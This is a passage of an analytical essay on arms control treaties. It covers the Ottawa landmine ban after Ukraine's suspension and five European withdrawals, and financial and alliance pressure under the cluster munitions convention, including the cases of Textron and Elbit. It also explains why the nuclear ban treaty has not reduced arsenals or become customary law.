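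Human Rights Watch replies that parties accept the ban "under any circumstances", so they agreed in advance to keep it even in an unusually terrible war. It also points to Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which leaves open how an outbreak of hostilities affects treaties. The second argument is weaker, because it removes Ukraine's chosen legal basis without showing that no other exists. Article 20 of the ban treaty seems to settle the matter anyway. It prevents a party from leaving during a war, so it would be strange if that party could get the same release by calling it a suspension.

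Ukraine cannot treat Russia's use of mines as a breach that frees it from its own promise under the Ottawa Convention. *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, explains that Russia never joined the treaty and so cannot breach it. A member has more options when it accuses another member. After mines injured Thai soldiers in 2025, Thailand accused Cambodia of laying them, which Cambodia denies. Both countries are parties, so the treaty's president could take up the incidents with both governments under the treaty's compliance procedure, which Ukraine cannot use against Russia.

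The parties answered Ukraine at their annual meeting in December 2025, which Ukraine did not attend. Austria, Belgium, Colombia, Norway and Switzerland had sent the UN formal objections, and Ireland had raised its objection with Ukraine directly. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) affirms that the treaty "does not allow" suspension. Campaigners had feared that the meeting would say only that the treaty did not provide for it. The meeting expressed regret over the five withdrawals but acknowledged that the states were exercising their sovereignty. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

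The meeting imposed no penalty, and Ukraine still makes and uses mines. The parties' main means of pressure was probably funding, since Ukraine received 28 percent of the world's money for mine clearance and related work in 2025. But cutting that funding would have punished Ukrainian farmers for the general staff's decision, and few members wanted to weaken a country under invasion.

### Whether the ban failed when it mattered

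On the pessimistic reading, members kept the ban while they had little use for mines, and some abandoned it when they felt threatened. Most of Russia's European neighbours in the treaty have left it or tried to suspend it. Russia has made no concession to bring them back. In TASS's *Five states' withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to weaken European security* (2026), Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, said the exits would damage regional security and dismissed the treaty as ineffective.

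Defenders of the treaty point out that 162 states remain, but this is less reassuring than it looks because most of them face no neighbour likely to invade. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new members since 2017, but neither was ever going to mine its borders. Lebanon joined in 2026, in the middle of a conflict. It is a better example because Israel, which has a far stronger army, is outside the treaty. But Lebanon probably has little military use for new mines, so it gave up little by joining. Norway matters more than all three because it borders Russia, like the five members that left, and has stayed, though its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with more than 1,300 for Finland's.

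The treaty's defenders also doubt that antipersonnel mines are worth having. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International says in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026) that nobody produced data during Poland's withdrawal showing that the mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine. A Polish politician, Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska, told the Ukrainian news agency UNN that Ukraine had used almost three million mines on its border at the start of the invasion and that they had greatly delayed the Russians. She gave no evidence in the passage UNN quotes, and the campaign's researchers, who have looked for Ukrainian mine use since 2022, have reported nothing on that scale.

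If Ploszka is right, the five made a military mistake, but that does not make the treaty a better model for other bans. If threatened members leave a ban on a weapon of doubtful value, they would presumably leave a ban on a weapon that wins battles even sooner. The case for pessimism about such bans is therefore strongest if mines are nearly useless, because the more useful mines are, the more impressive it is that Norway stays and that the other members kept the ban for so long.

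Researchers could get better military evidence by comparing stretches of the Ukrainian front where the defenders had antipersonnel mines with similar stretches where they had only antitank mines, trenches and drones. They would need to know how many defenders each stretch required and how often assaults broke through. They would also have to account for commanders putting mines where they expect the heaviest attacks, which can make mines look less effective than they are.

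On the pessimistic reading, more members will leave as they come under threat, including some far from Russia. On the defenders' reading, the exits will stop at five, the new mines will stay in depots, and Ukraine will destroy its stocks and the states that left will return after the war. The United Kingdom told the December meeting that it hoped the withdrawals would be temporary. No sixth state had completed a withdrawal by November 2026, but the political evidence will take years to come in.

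### Treaty designs that would have helped, and their price

A reciprocity clause releases a member from the ban when its enemy is not bound by the ban or does not observe it. Many states attached such a condition to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which turned a ban on using poison gas into something closer to a promise not to use it first. The landmine campaign ICBL (2025) says that in 1997 the overwhelming majority of negotiators rejected a proposed temporary exception to the mine ban for conflicts with outsiders or armed groups.

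Such an exception would have made Ukraine's mines lawful from the first day of the invasion. But it might not have kept the five in the treaty unless it also let them store mines and train with them in peacetime, because otherwise they would have had none ready when the exception applied. Members would then keep their depots and factories, and the treaty would lose most of what separates it from the Geneva Protocol. The threat of retaliation would also deter less than it did with gas. Mines mainly hurt an advancing army, so an invader that lays them to hold captured ground has to fear mines in return only if it plans to advance further.

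Conditional entry into force prevents one-sided restraint at the outset, because no state is bound until certain others have joined. But it also gives states that hold the weapon a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and it has never entered into force because several of them have not ratified. If Lithuania's duties under the cluster munitions ban had depended on its neighbours joining, including Russia, they would never have begun. The same condition in the mine ban would have let all five states keep the stocks they destroyed.

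A security guarantee is meant to lower q, the chance of war, while leaving the ban intact. Ukraine's experience with the Budapest Memorandum shows that a written assurance may offer little protection. The five states that left had a much stronger promise as NATO members, but they still wanted mines. To change their minds, allies would probably have had to station more troops on the border or pay for other ways to slow an invasion, such as antivehicle mines, fortifications and drones. Either would cost far more than signing a ban, and most of the ban's members are not in NATO and have no reason to pay.

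## How bans put pressure on manufacturers, investors and allies

Parties to a weapons ban can put pressure on states outside it through the companies, banks and bases those states depend on. The Convention on Cluster Munitions best shows how far this works. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets, many of which fail to explode and stay dangerous for years. The convention forbids its parties to use, produce, transfer or stockpile the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) counts 112 parties and finds no confirmed use by any of them since states adopted the convention in 2008. The United States, Russia, Israel and Ukraine have not joined.

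The Convention on Cluster Munitions has unusual leverage because of which countries have joined it. Its parties include 23 of NATO's 32 members and 19 of the European Union's 27, according to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, the annual survey by the Cluster Munition Coalition, which campaigned for the ban. Many of these countries have large banks and pension funds, and several host American troops.

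### Whether an investor assists a manufacturer

Article 1 of the convention forbids a party to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the convention bans. Without this clause, a state could destroy its own cluster munitions and go on selling fuzes to a bomb factory abroad. The clause does not bind non-parties, but it limits the help they can get from parties.

The treaty does not mention financing. Campaigners argue that a factory cannot run without capital, so a bank that lends to a manufacturer assists production. Others argue that a lender or investor assists only if it knowingly contributes to the banned act. A loan to build a bomblet assembly line clearly meets that test. But buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no new money, and a fund that tracks a stock index may hold those shares although no manager chose them. The hardest case is a general loan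 to a conglomerate. The bank may intend it for the aircraft division, but it frees other cash for the bomb division.

Governments differ on whether to ban investment in companies that make cluster munitions. Belgium did so in 2007, a year before states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ireland, Luxembourg, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain and Italy later passed bans of varying scope. The British government said in 2009 that its law would ban direct financing of production but not indirect financing. Germany's law does not expressly ban investment, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, and in 2013 its foreign ministry spoke only of what it "expects" from financial institutions.

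Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest survey, reports that only 33 parties have passed a specific law to carry out the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Another 42 consider their existing laws sufficient. Lenders in many member countries therefore have no clear rule on investment.

### From an exclusion list to a closed production line

Financial pressure usually starts when campaign researchers compile a list of producers from contracts, company reports and arms fairs. A fund then sells its shares in the listed companies and refuses to buy more. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, for example, excluded the American conglomerate Textron in January 2009 because it made cluster munitions.

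When an investor sells shares in a company, another investor pays for them, so the company itself loses no money. The sale hurts the company only if the share price falls, which makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares and reduces the value of the managers' own shares. A bank that refuses a loan affects the company more directly, unless other banks offer the same terms.

Exclusion lowers a company's share price more when the funds that exclude it hold more capital. If they hold a tenth of all capital, the remaining investors have to hold about 11 percent more of the company than before, and a small discount will probably persuade them. If they hold half, the remaining investors have to hold twice as much and will want a larger discount, because more of their money then depends on one company.

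Managers can compare that cost with the weapon's yearly profit, P. If the company uses capital of K, and exclusion raises its cost of capital (the yearly return that investors demand) by d, dropping the weapon pays when K × d > P.

In a hypothetical example, a conglomerate with $10 billion of capital and a d of 0.2 percentage points loses $20 million a year through exclusion, so it should close a bomb line that earns $10 million a year. A specialist with $200 million of capital and the same d loses only $0.4 million, so it should keep a line that earns the same amount. A specialist in shells or AI models also cannot drop its main product without becoming a different business. For a state-owned arsenal funded by its government, d may be zero.

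### Why Textron stopped

Textron, a conglomerate that made aircraft, vehicles and industrial products, also had a small business making the Sensor Fuzed Weapon (CBU-105), an air-dropped cluster munition designed to attack vehicles. On 30 August 2016 its board decided to stop producing the weapon. Textron's *Form 8-K* (2016), a filing with the American securities regulator, explains that orders had fallen. It adds that the weapon had relied on foreign customers, whose purchases needed approval from the executive branch and Congress, and that the "current political environment" made approval hard to get. The filing does not mention investors or the convention.

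Textron needed foreign customers because the US government had last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007. BankTrack, a group that monitors banks, records a possible sale of 510 CBU-105 cluster bombs to India in 2008, worth up to $375 million with all options. But since 2007, US law had allowed exports only of cluster munitions with a failure rate below 1 percent, and only if the buyer did not use them in civilian areas.

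That law became relevant during the war in Yemen. Human Rights Watch (2016) published a photograph of a CBU-105 canister that had failed in an attack on a cement factory's quarry, with two submunitions still attached. At the end of May 2016 the White House quietly suspended cluster munition transfers to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch thought the Saudi-led coalition's apparent breaches of the export conditions had probably influenced the US government. A proposal to write the suspension into law won 40 Republican votes but failed in the House of Representatives on 16 June, by 216 votes to 204 (Human Rights Watch, 2016). Textron gave up the weapon eleven weeks after the vote.

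Human Rights Watch calls the convention "crucial" to the US decision to suspend cluster munition sales to Saudi Arabia. This is hard to establish, because the US export rule on cluster munitions predates the convention and the immediate cause of the suspension was harm to civilians in Yemen. The convention probably helped less directly, by making cluster munitions a separate category of weapon in public debate. Members of Congress could then vote against selling them to Saudi Arabia without opposing arms sales in general.

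The day after Textron announced that it would stop making cluster munitions, a stock analyst wrote that the weapon had limited the "ownability" of the company's shares among foreign funds, and that dropping it could open the shares to "most of Europe". His note, quoted in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions*, is the best evidence that investors affected the decision. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that tracks investment in weapons makers, names the analyst as Carter Copeland and concludes that financial pressure appears to have influenced the company.

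Copeland's note is good evidence that exclusion lists had left fewer possible shareholders, but weaker evidence about the board's motives. He also described the benefit as hidden and warned investors not to overlook it, which suggests that the market had paid little attention to the exclusions. Most likely, the loss of export orders reduced P until even a modest K × d was enough to tip the decision.

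Textron did not accept the moral case for the ban. Its spokesman still called the weapon "smart, reliable" and fully compliant with American policy, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). Inside Defense reported that the company had two orders left to complete. The research firm Profundo warned that a company with no principled objection might reconsider its withdrawal after a change of government in Washington, according to a newsletter excerpt in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Newsletter by Profundo discusses Textron's withdrawal from producing cluster munitions*.

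The 2025 survey, however, still treats Textron's exit as the end of cluster munition production by the last American manufacturer. The decision also ended work at a supplier. Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production* reports that Orbital ATK stopped making a rocket motor used only in this weapon. To restart production, Textron or a competitor would now have to rebuild a supply chain, which is a stronger barrier than Textron's opinion of the weapon.

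### When private firms stop and a state-owned firm takes over

Singapore Technologies Engineering gives clearer evidence of investors' influence than Textron, which never said that investors had influenced it. The company was the only cluster munition manufacturer in Singapore, which is outside the convention, and it announced in 2015 that it no longer made the weapons. Its president wrote to PAX, a campaign group, that this was partly because "we often get asked by the investment community" about them, though he may have chosen a reason that would please the group.

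Investors got one Israeli company to stop making a cluster weapon, but the weapon survived. The private company Elbit Systems bought IMI Systems, Israel's last known cluster munition manufacturer, in 2018. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that Elbit cancelled IMI's new artillery shell, the M999, after a backlash from investors in countries that had signed the convention. In October 2020, Elbit confirmed to PAX that it had discontinued the M999 and every other munition the convention bans.

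The US Army later adopted the M999 under a new name, the XM1208. In September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year, $210 million contract for it with Tomer, a company owned by the Israeli government, without inviting other bids. Tomer's total sales in the previous year were $173 million. Because Tomer is state-owned, investors who exclude cluster munition makers have no shares in it to sell, and neither Israel nor the United States has joined the ban.

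Israel set up Tomer in 2018, the year Elbit bought IMI, so it probably did not create the company to get around Elbit's later promise, but the arrangement had that effect. The Intercept also found a 2024 army publication that lists Elbit as a production partner for the new shell. Elbit did not answer The Intercept's questions, and the 2025 survey says it is unclear whether the original manufacturer is involved. If Elbit is still supplying parts, the promise investors obtained covers less than it appears to.

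American officials describe the XM1208 as a safer weapon. It releases nine bomblets that burst in the air, each with 1,200 pieces of tungsten, and the army wants fewer than 1 percent to fail. The convention exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions only if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. A bomblet that sprays tungsten over an area does not engage a single target, so the XM1208 very probably falls under the ban.

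The failure rate is also uncertain. The manufacturer of an earlier Israeli bomblet, the M85, advertised a hazardous dud rate below 0.1 percent. Researchers from Norwegian People's Aid who examined strikes in Lebanon in 2006 found that about 10 percent had failed to explode.

### Whether other investors replaced those who left

Whenever a fund sells shares, other investors buy them. The price they pay matters to the company, but the campaigners' figures do not measure it.

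A BankTrack headline from October 2009 put leading institutions' investment in cluster bombs at $20 billion. PAX's 2016 report put the figure at more than $28 billion. Over the same period, more institutions adopted exclusion policies, and a co-author of the PAX report said that the number with comprehensive policies had risen (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2016). These figures suggest that less scrupulous investors more than replaced the money withdrawn.

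But the totals are a poor guide. They count all the money invested in a company, although Textron, for example, spent most of it on other products. Share prices also rose steeply between 2009 and 2016, so an unchanged holding would have counted for more by the end of that period. The totals also depend on which companies are listed. Stop Explosive Investments was still naming Textron's investors in 2018 and urging them to make the company end any remaining involvement. A proper test would compare the borrowing costs and share prices of excluded companies with those of similar companies, before and after large funds sold their holdings.

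Some funds in member countries never divested. Times Higher Education's *Stop investing in arms trade, university pension fund is told* describes how the British universities' pension fund, which managed almost £50 billion, defended its investment in Textron. The fund said it did not exclude any sector "on purely ethical grounds" and pointed out that Textron was a diversified manufacturer that had announced the end of its cluster munition production. The announcement thus helped Textron with investors who had been under pressure to sell. Copeland had predicted that it would help with investors who had already excluded the company.

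Nuclear weapons producers are harder to pressure through divestment. The nuclear ban treaty also forbids assistance, but few countries with large financial centres have joined it. The companies that build the missiles and submarines include Boeing, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems, which are far bigger than most cluster munition makers and belong to the main stock indexes. PAX counted 101 financial institutions with policies against investing in nuclear weapons producers in early 2022, but investors still had hundreds of billions of dollars invested in those companies. K is therefore large, as it was for Textron, but so is P. Each company's customer is its own government, which needs the product and can buy it without export approvals. A government that regards a supplier as essential can also pay it more to offset higher borrowing costs.

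European investors have been under pressure since 2022 to finance rearmament, and some exclusion rules have become looser. In June 2025 the European Commission moved to narrow the exclusion of weapons makers in its rules for climate benchmarks, the stock indexes that many green funds follow. The new rule replaces "controversial" weapons with "prohibited" weapons, meaning antipersonnel mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. Fund managers can apparently keep excluding a type of weapon when political opinion shifts if a convention with many European members bans it. The nuclear ban treaty does not yet have that support.

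Even for cluster munitions, financial pressure does not appear to have stopped production inside the European Union. Human Rights Watch lists nine states with evidence of new production in the latest survey period: Poland, Romania, China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and South Korea. The previous survey found such evidence in only four. The increase may partly reflect better information, but it does not suggest that a shortage of capital is holding producers back.

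### What Article 21 lets allies do together

The states that negotiated the convention knew that some of them would fight alongside the United States. If the ban on assistance applied without exception, a Canadian officer who helped plan an air campaign could break the law because an American pilot dropped a cluster bomb. Article 21 therefore lets parties take part in military cooperation and operations with states outside the convention that might use cluster munitions. A party still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or expressly request their use when it alone chooses the munitions.

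The same article requires parties to encourage non-member states to join, tell them about the convention's obligations and make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The Canadian officer may share a headquarters with Americans who have these weapons, but Canada is supposed to argue against using them.

Critics think the exception undoes much of the rule, since a party can still refuel the aircraft, share the intelligence and protect the base. Defenders reply that most NATO members could not have joined without it, and so would have had no duty to discourage anyone. The defenders have the stronger argument on membership. But the duty to discourage is weak, because a government can satisfy it with a diplomatic statement, and the text does not oblige it to withhold help if the statement fails.

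Article 21 also leaves open whether a party may let an ally keep cluster munitions at a base on its territory or move them across that territory. Under the convention, a transfer involves a change of ownership and control as well as physical movement, so a party does not "transfer" American shells when an American convoy drives them across its land. Anyone who argues that transit is illegal therefore has to rely on the ban on assistance, and the other side can answer that Article 21 permits military cooperation.

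### American shells in Germany and the transfers to Ukraine

In peacetime, pressure from allies won a limited concession from the United States. Around 2010 it removed its cluster munitions from Norway and the United Kingdom, both of which had joined the convention banning them. This made storage somewhat less convenient, but the United States kept the weapons.

Germany faced a harder test when the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced seven transfers, including artillery shells and ballistic missiles with cluster warheads. A German media investigation in July 2024 found that some of the shells had come from a US Army depot at Miesau, in western Germany, and had crossed Germany and Poland to reach Ukraine. Germany's own law bans the transit of cluster munitions, which gives it a stronger case for objecting than the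 convention alone would. But the government has never stated a clear position on foreign stockpiles. Diplomatic cables released by WikiLeaks in 2011 show only that it had discussed the American stocks with Washington.

Germany was one of at least 22 countries that expressed concern about the American decision. It could have done more, because the depot and roads were on its territory and it had a statute it could use, but the shells still got through. An article in Responsible Statecraft urged Germany to oppose any transit and to tell the United States to remove its stocks. The German government had strong reasons not to, since it was arming Ukraine and depended on American protection. Pressure through an ally works only if the ally is willing to accept the consequences of a quarrel, and Germany would have been quarrelling over help for a country it wanted to survive.

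The transfers also bypassed the American rule that had hurt Textron. The Biden administration overrode the 1 percent limit on failure rates in export law. The Pentagon claimed that the shells failed no more than 2.35 percent of the time, while the Cluster Munition Coalition puts the historical rate at 6 to 14 percent. In July 2025 a House committee voted 42 to 15 against cutting off money for cluster munition transfers. In 2016 the proposed ban on sales to Saudi Arabia had failed by 12 votes in the full House. The votes are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that members of Congress care a good deal about who receives the weapon.

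Parties have been stricter when they had little to lose. At an arms fair in Paris in June 2024, Indian and South Korean exhibitors advertised cluster munitions, which is punishable under French law by up to ten years in prison. The organisers closed the stands after Amnesty International alerted them. The exporters lost some publicity but could still advertise elsewhere.

In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a larger transfer, in which nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions would go from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies, according to Handicap International. Bulgaria is a party to the convention, which forbids it to transfer cluster munitions "directly or indirectly", so its government would have to explain why a Bulgarian company is allowed to help deliver them. Press reports also described a Greek plan to send cluster munitions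 through the Czech Republic, another party, but the campaign's researchers could not confirm that any were delivered.

### An American complaint about "capability gaps"

Some of the strongest testimony that these bans constrain non-signatories comes from their critics. *Why the U.S. Must Unsign the Arms Trade Treaty in 2018* (Bromund 2018), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes Jim Shields, then head of the US Army's ammunition programme. Shields said in May 2017 that the "Ottawa accord" drove American policy on landmines even though the United States had not signed it, and that the policy on cluster munitions had created "capability gaps that we are really concerned about".

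Under that 2008 policy, the United States planned to stop using its older, failure-prone cluster munitions by 2019 and to develop models with a failure rate below 1 percent. Bromund regards this as a move towards compliance with a treaty the country had rejected. Both men had reasons to stress the constraint, since Shields wanted money for new ammunition and Bromund wanted Washington to reject another treaty. But they were complaining about the constraint, and campaigners with the opposite interest claim the same effect.

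American spending on substitutes for cluster munitions is fairly good evidence that the ban influenced the United States, which has not signed it. A rocket warhead that uses 160,000 tungsten fragments instead of bomblets went into production in 2015, and the army has budgeted more than $600 million for 2022–2029 to replace its older cluster shells. The ban is not the only explanation, however. Unexploded American bomblets killed American soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War, and an army that plans to advance over ground it has shelled wants reliable fuzes regardless of which treaties other countries have signed.

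The constraint weakened once the army had to choose between following the policy and keeping its weapons. In November 2017, six months after Shields spoke, the Pentagon allowed commanders to keep using older cluster munitions until it had enough of the safer models. Part of the money for replacements has gone to the XM1208, which is also a cluster munition.

According to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), the United States has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009. That would be an impressive record for a country that has a large arsenal and has not joined the ban, though most of its wars since then offered few of the massed targets that armies want the weapon for. The record is also in some doubt, because The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports allegations, which the campaign's researchers could not verify,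 that Israel, the United States or both used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026.

American diplomacy has changed more clearly. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the convention. Russia was the only other state to vote against it, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 from outside the convention. Recorded casualties rose from 314 in 2024 to 1,063 in 2025, including 927 in Ukraine.

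In a working paper for their September 2026 review conference (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026), the parties promise to discourage non-parties "in every possible way" from using, making or transferring cluster munitions. Bulgaria can act on that promise by refusing to let its company take part in the Turkish transfer to Ukraine. Türkiye could probably find another route, but the shipment would take longer and cost more.

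## Why the nuclear ban treaty has not reduced nuclear arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. None has joined the nuclear ban treaty or said that it cut its arsenal because of the treaty. They are harder to influence than the states that hold mines or cluster munitions. An army can stop laying mines and keep a few million in storage in case it decides to use them again, but a nuclear-armed state that complied with the ban would lose its deterrent and might need years to rebuild it.

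### What the treaty bans and how it is supposed to work

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty at the United Nations. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. Chatham House (2021) notes that the treaty reached the required 50 ratifications on 24 October 2020 and entered into force on 22 January 2021. It now has 75 parties, and another 26 states have signed without ratifying. (Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted only 21 of these. They may have subtracted parties from signatories, which gives too low a figure because some parties acceded without signing.)

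Parties to the nuclear ban treaty may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Shetty and Raynova, in *Breakthrough or Breakpoint?*, also list a ban on letting another state station nuclear weapons on a party's territory. The treaty forbids helping anyone do any of this, and it has no equivalent of Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention, which lets parties fight alongside allies that use cluster munitions.

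A state with nuclear weapons may disarm before or after joining the treaty. If it joins first, it must take its weapons off operational status at once and destroy them within ten years, a deadline the parties set in 2022.

Most parties to the ban treaty gave up very little by joining, because nearly every state without nuclear weapons had already promised not to acquire them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) and obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Other governments grew tired of waiting for results and negotiated the ban without those five states.

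The treaty's supporters never expected nuclear-armed states to sign soon. Sauer and Reveraert (2018), in *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, describe a slower process in which a large majority of states declares the weapons unacceptable, giving citizens and members of parliament in nuclear-armed democracies and their allies a standard to hold their governments to. Beatrice Fihn, who then led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), argued that stigma can make a weapon incompatible with the identity a state wants to have. Leaders may come to believe this themselves, or voters may push them to act as if they did. Sauer and Reveraert also expect some pressure from banks and pension funds that divest.

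### Why stigma works less well on possession than on use

Sauer and Reveraert point out that stigma works only if the stigmatised party shares the beliefs of those who disapprove. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states share only some of those beliefs. In 2010 they joined other NPT members in expressing deep concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, but they do not regard owning nuclear weapons as shameful.

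The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, whom Sauer and Reveraert cite, finds that a taboo on using nuclear weapons grew even during the Cold War. The taboo did not extend to possession, and American leaders who thought nobody should use the weapons were still unwilling to give up deterrence. The taboo may even make possession easier to defend, because a government can say it keeps nuclear weapons so that nobody will use them.

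Under the landmine test (B > S × p), the nuclear campaign also has little to gain from monitoring. Monitoring raised p, the chance of exposure, for mines, but p is already close to 1 for nuclear weapons. Eight of the nine holders openly say that they have them, since a secret arsenal deters nobody, and almost everyone assumes that Israel has them too. The campaign therefore has to rely on raising S, the political damage, above B, the benefit of having the weapons, which governments equate with national survival.

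Campaigners against mines can also point to thousands of casualties a year, whereas the main harm from possessing nuclear weapons is the risk of a future war or accident. Nuclear states weigh that risk against the benefit they claim from deterrence, which they credit with preventing direct war between great powers since 1945. Neither side can prove its estimate. The campaign for the nuclear ban probably gives so much attention to people harmed by nuclear tests partly because nuclear arsenals have harmed these people without being used in war.

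Nuclear weapons also carry prestige, which few politicians have attached to landmines. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. As mayor of London, Boris Johnson warned that giving up Britain's Trident missiles would turn the country into "a kind of military capon".

Sauer and Reveraert identify four ways in which a state can cope with stigma without changing its policy, and they find examples of each:

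- It can avoid the subject. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and European countries that host American bombs will not discuss them.
- It can deny that the stigma applies to it, as the United States, Britain and France did when they rejected the treaty.
- It can claim that the weapons serve a higher purpose, usually the survival of the state or international order.
- It can blame an enemy. India points to China and Pakistan, and Pakistan points to India.

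The treaty's supporters cite South Africa as their best example of a state that gave up nuclear weapons under foreign disapproval. It decided at the end of the 1980s to dismantle its small arsenal, and President F. W. de Klerk later described this as part of the country's move from pariah to accepted member of the international community. But South Africa was a pariah mainly because of apartheid, which it was ending at about the same time. Its arsenal had been secret, so foreign disapproval of the bomb can hardly have been the main pressure. The military case for the arsenal had also weakened as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended. The example shows that a government may give up nuclear weapons to regain its standing when it no longer needs them much, which is also roughly how the stigma against landmines worked.

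### Why customary law has not reached the holders

Customary law could bind nuclear-armed states that have not signed the treaty. A customary rule requires that states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*). General practice seems to support the ban, since 188 of the world's 197 states have no nuclear weapons.

That 188 states have no nuclear weapons is weak evidence of a customary ban on them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that abstention supports a custom only if states abstain because they feel a duty to. Many of the 188 could not build a bomb, and nearly all had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to try. More than thirty also rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

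*North Sea Continental Shelf*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1969, is the leading case on how a treaty rule becomes customary law. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed along a line equidistant from each country's coast. A 1958 convention prescribed this method, but West Germany had signed the convention without ratifying it, and the method would give it a small share because of the shape of its coast. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the method had become customary law and bound West Germany anyway.

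The Court disagreed by eleven votes to six. It said that very wide participation in a convention might be enough to create custom, even within a short time, if it included the states "whose interests were specially affected". Outside the convention, state practice, including that of the specially affected states, had to be extensive and virtually uniform. The Court gave little weight to the practice of states that had joined the convention or were about to, because they were presumably applying it.

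On this reasoning, the 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty cannot turn its rules into customary international law simply by obeying them. The practice of states outside the treaty counts most, and those with the most at stake are keeping and modernising their nuclear weapons.

Supporters can object that nuclear-armed states are not the only specially affected states. The Soviet Union carried out more than 450 nuclear tests in Kazakhstan, and Britain and the United States tested weapons on an island that now belongs to Kiribati. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have both joined the ban. The International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and develops international law, said in 2018 that "specially affected" should not be a synonym for powerful. The objection is fair, but it only adds states to the group whose practice counts, and that group still includes the nine whose weapons the rule would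 abolish.

Even if a customary ban formed, nuclear-armed states could claim to be persistent objectors. A state that clearly and consistently opposes a rule while it is forming is not bound by it afterwards. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, the International Court of Justice said that a supposed ten-mile limit on closing off bays would not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it.

The United States, Britain and France began objecting on the day states adopted the nuclear ban treaty. In a joint statement, which Sauer and Reveraert quote, they said, "We do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it." They added that their legal obligations would not change and that they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law. Russia and China joined them in a similar statement in 2018, and India and Pakistan made the same point separately. Persistent objection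 does not exempt a state from a peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide, but a rule becomes one only if the international community as a whole accepts it.

The International Court of Justice came closest to ruling on the legality of nuclear weapons in its 1996 advisory opinion. The UN General Assembly had asked whether the threat or use of the weapons was ever lawful. The judges found, by eleven votes to three, that neither custom nor treaty law contained a comprehensive and universal ban. They then split seven to seven, and the president used his casting vote. The Court thus held that threat or use would "generally" violate the laws of war, but that it could not say whether this would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake.

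The judges considered the argument that fifty years without nuclear use had created a customary rule against it. They noted that states disagreed deeply about what those years meant, because nuclear-armed states had reserved the right to use the weapons under a policy of deterrence. General Assembly resolutions condemning nuclear weapons showed an emerging belief that use was illegal, but many states had voted against them or abstained. If fifty years of non-use did not create a rule against use, there is far less basis for a rule against possession, because all nine nuclear-armed states have kept their weapons.

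For the same reasons, a customary rule rarely forms against a few determined holders. When dozens of states hold a weapon of modest value, some give it up each year, and the rest begin to look like exceptions. But only nine states hold nuclear weapons, and they consider them vital. Each one's practice therefore matters a great deal to whether a custom forms, and each has the legal staff and the motive to object early. A customary rule against possession might still bind a tenth state that acquired nuclear weapons after failing to object, but the NPT and related export controls already cover nearly every candidate.

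A court would also need jurisdiction over the nuclear-armed states. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine of them at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only those three cases went ahead. In 2016 the judges dismissed them because they found that the parties had no legal dispute when the suits began. The vote in the British case was another tie, which the court's president decided.

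### What has happened to arsenals and alliances

The fall in the total number of warheads since 2017 is weak evidence for the treaty's success, because the totals include retired warheads that the United States and Russia are slowly dismantling. Sauer and Reveraert put the total at about 15,000 in 2018. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) of 12,241 in January 2025, about 18 percent lower. SIPRI estimated that about 9,600 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, close to the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of roughly 9,400 for 2017. SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose from about 270 warheads in 2017 to 600 in 2025.

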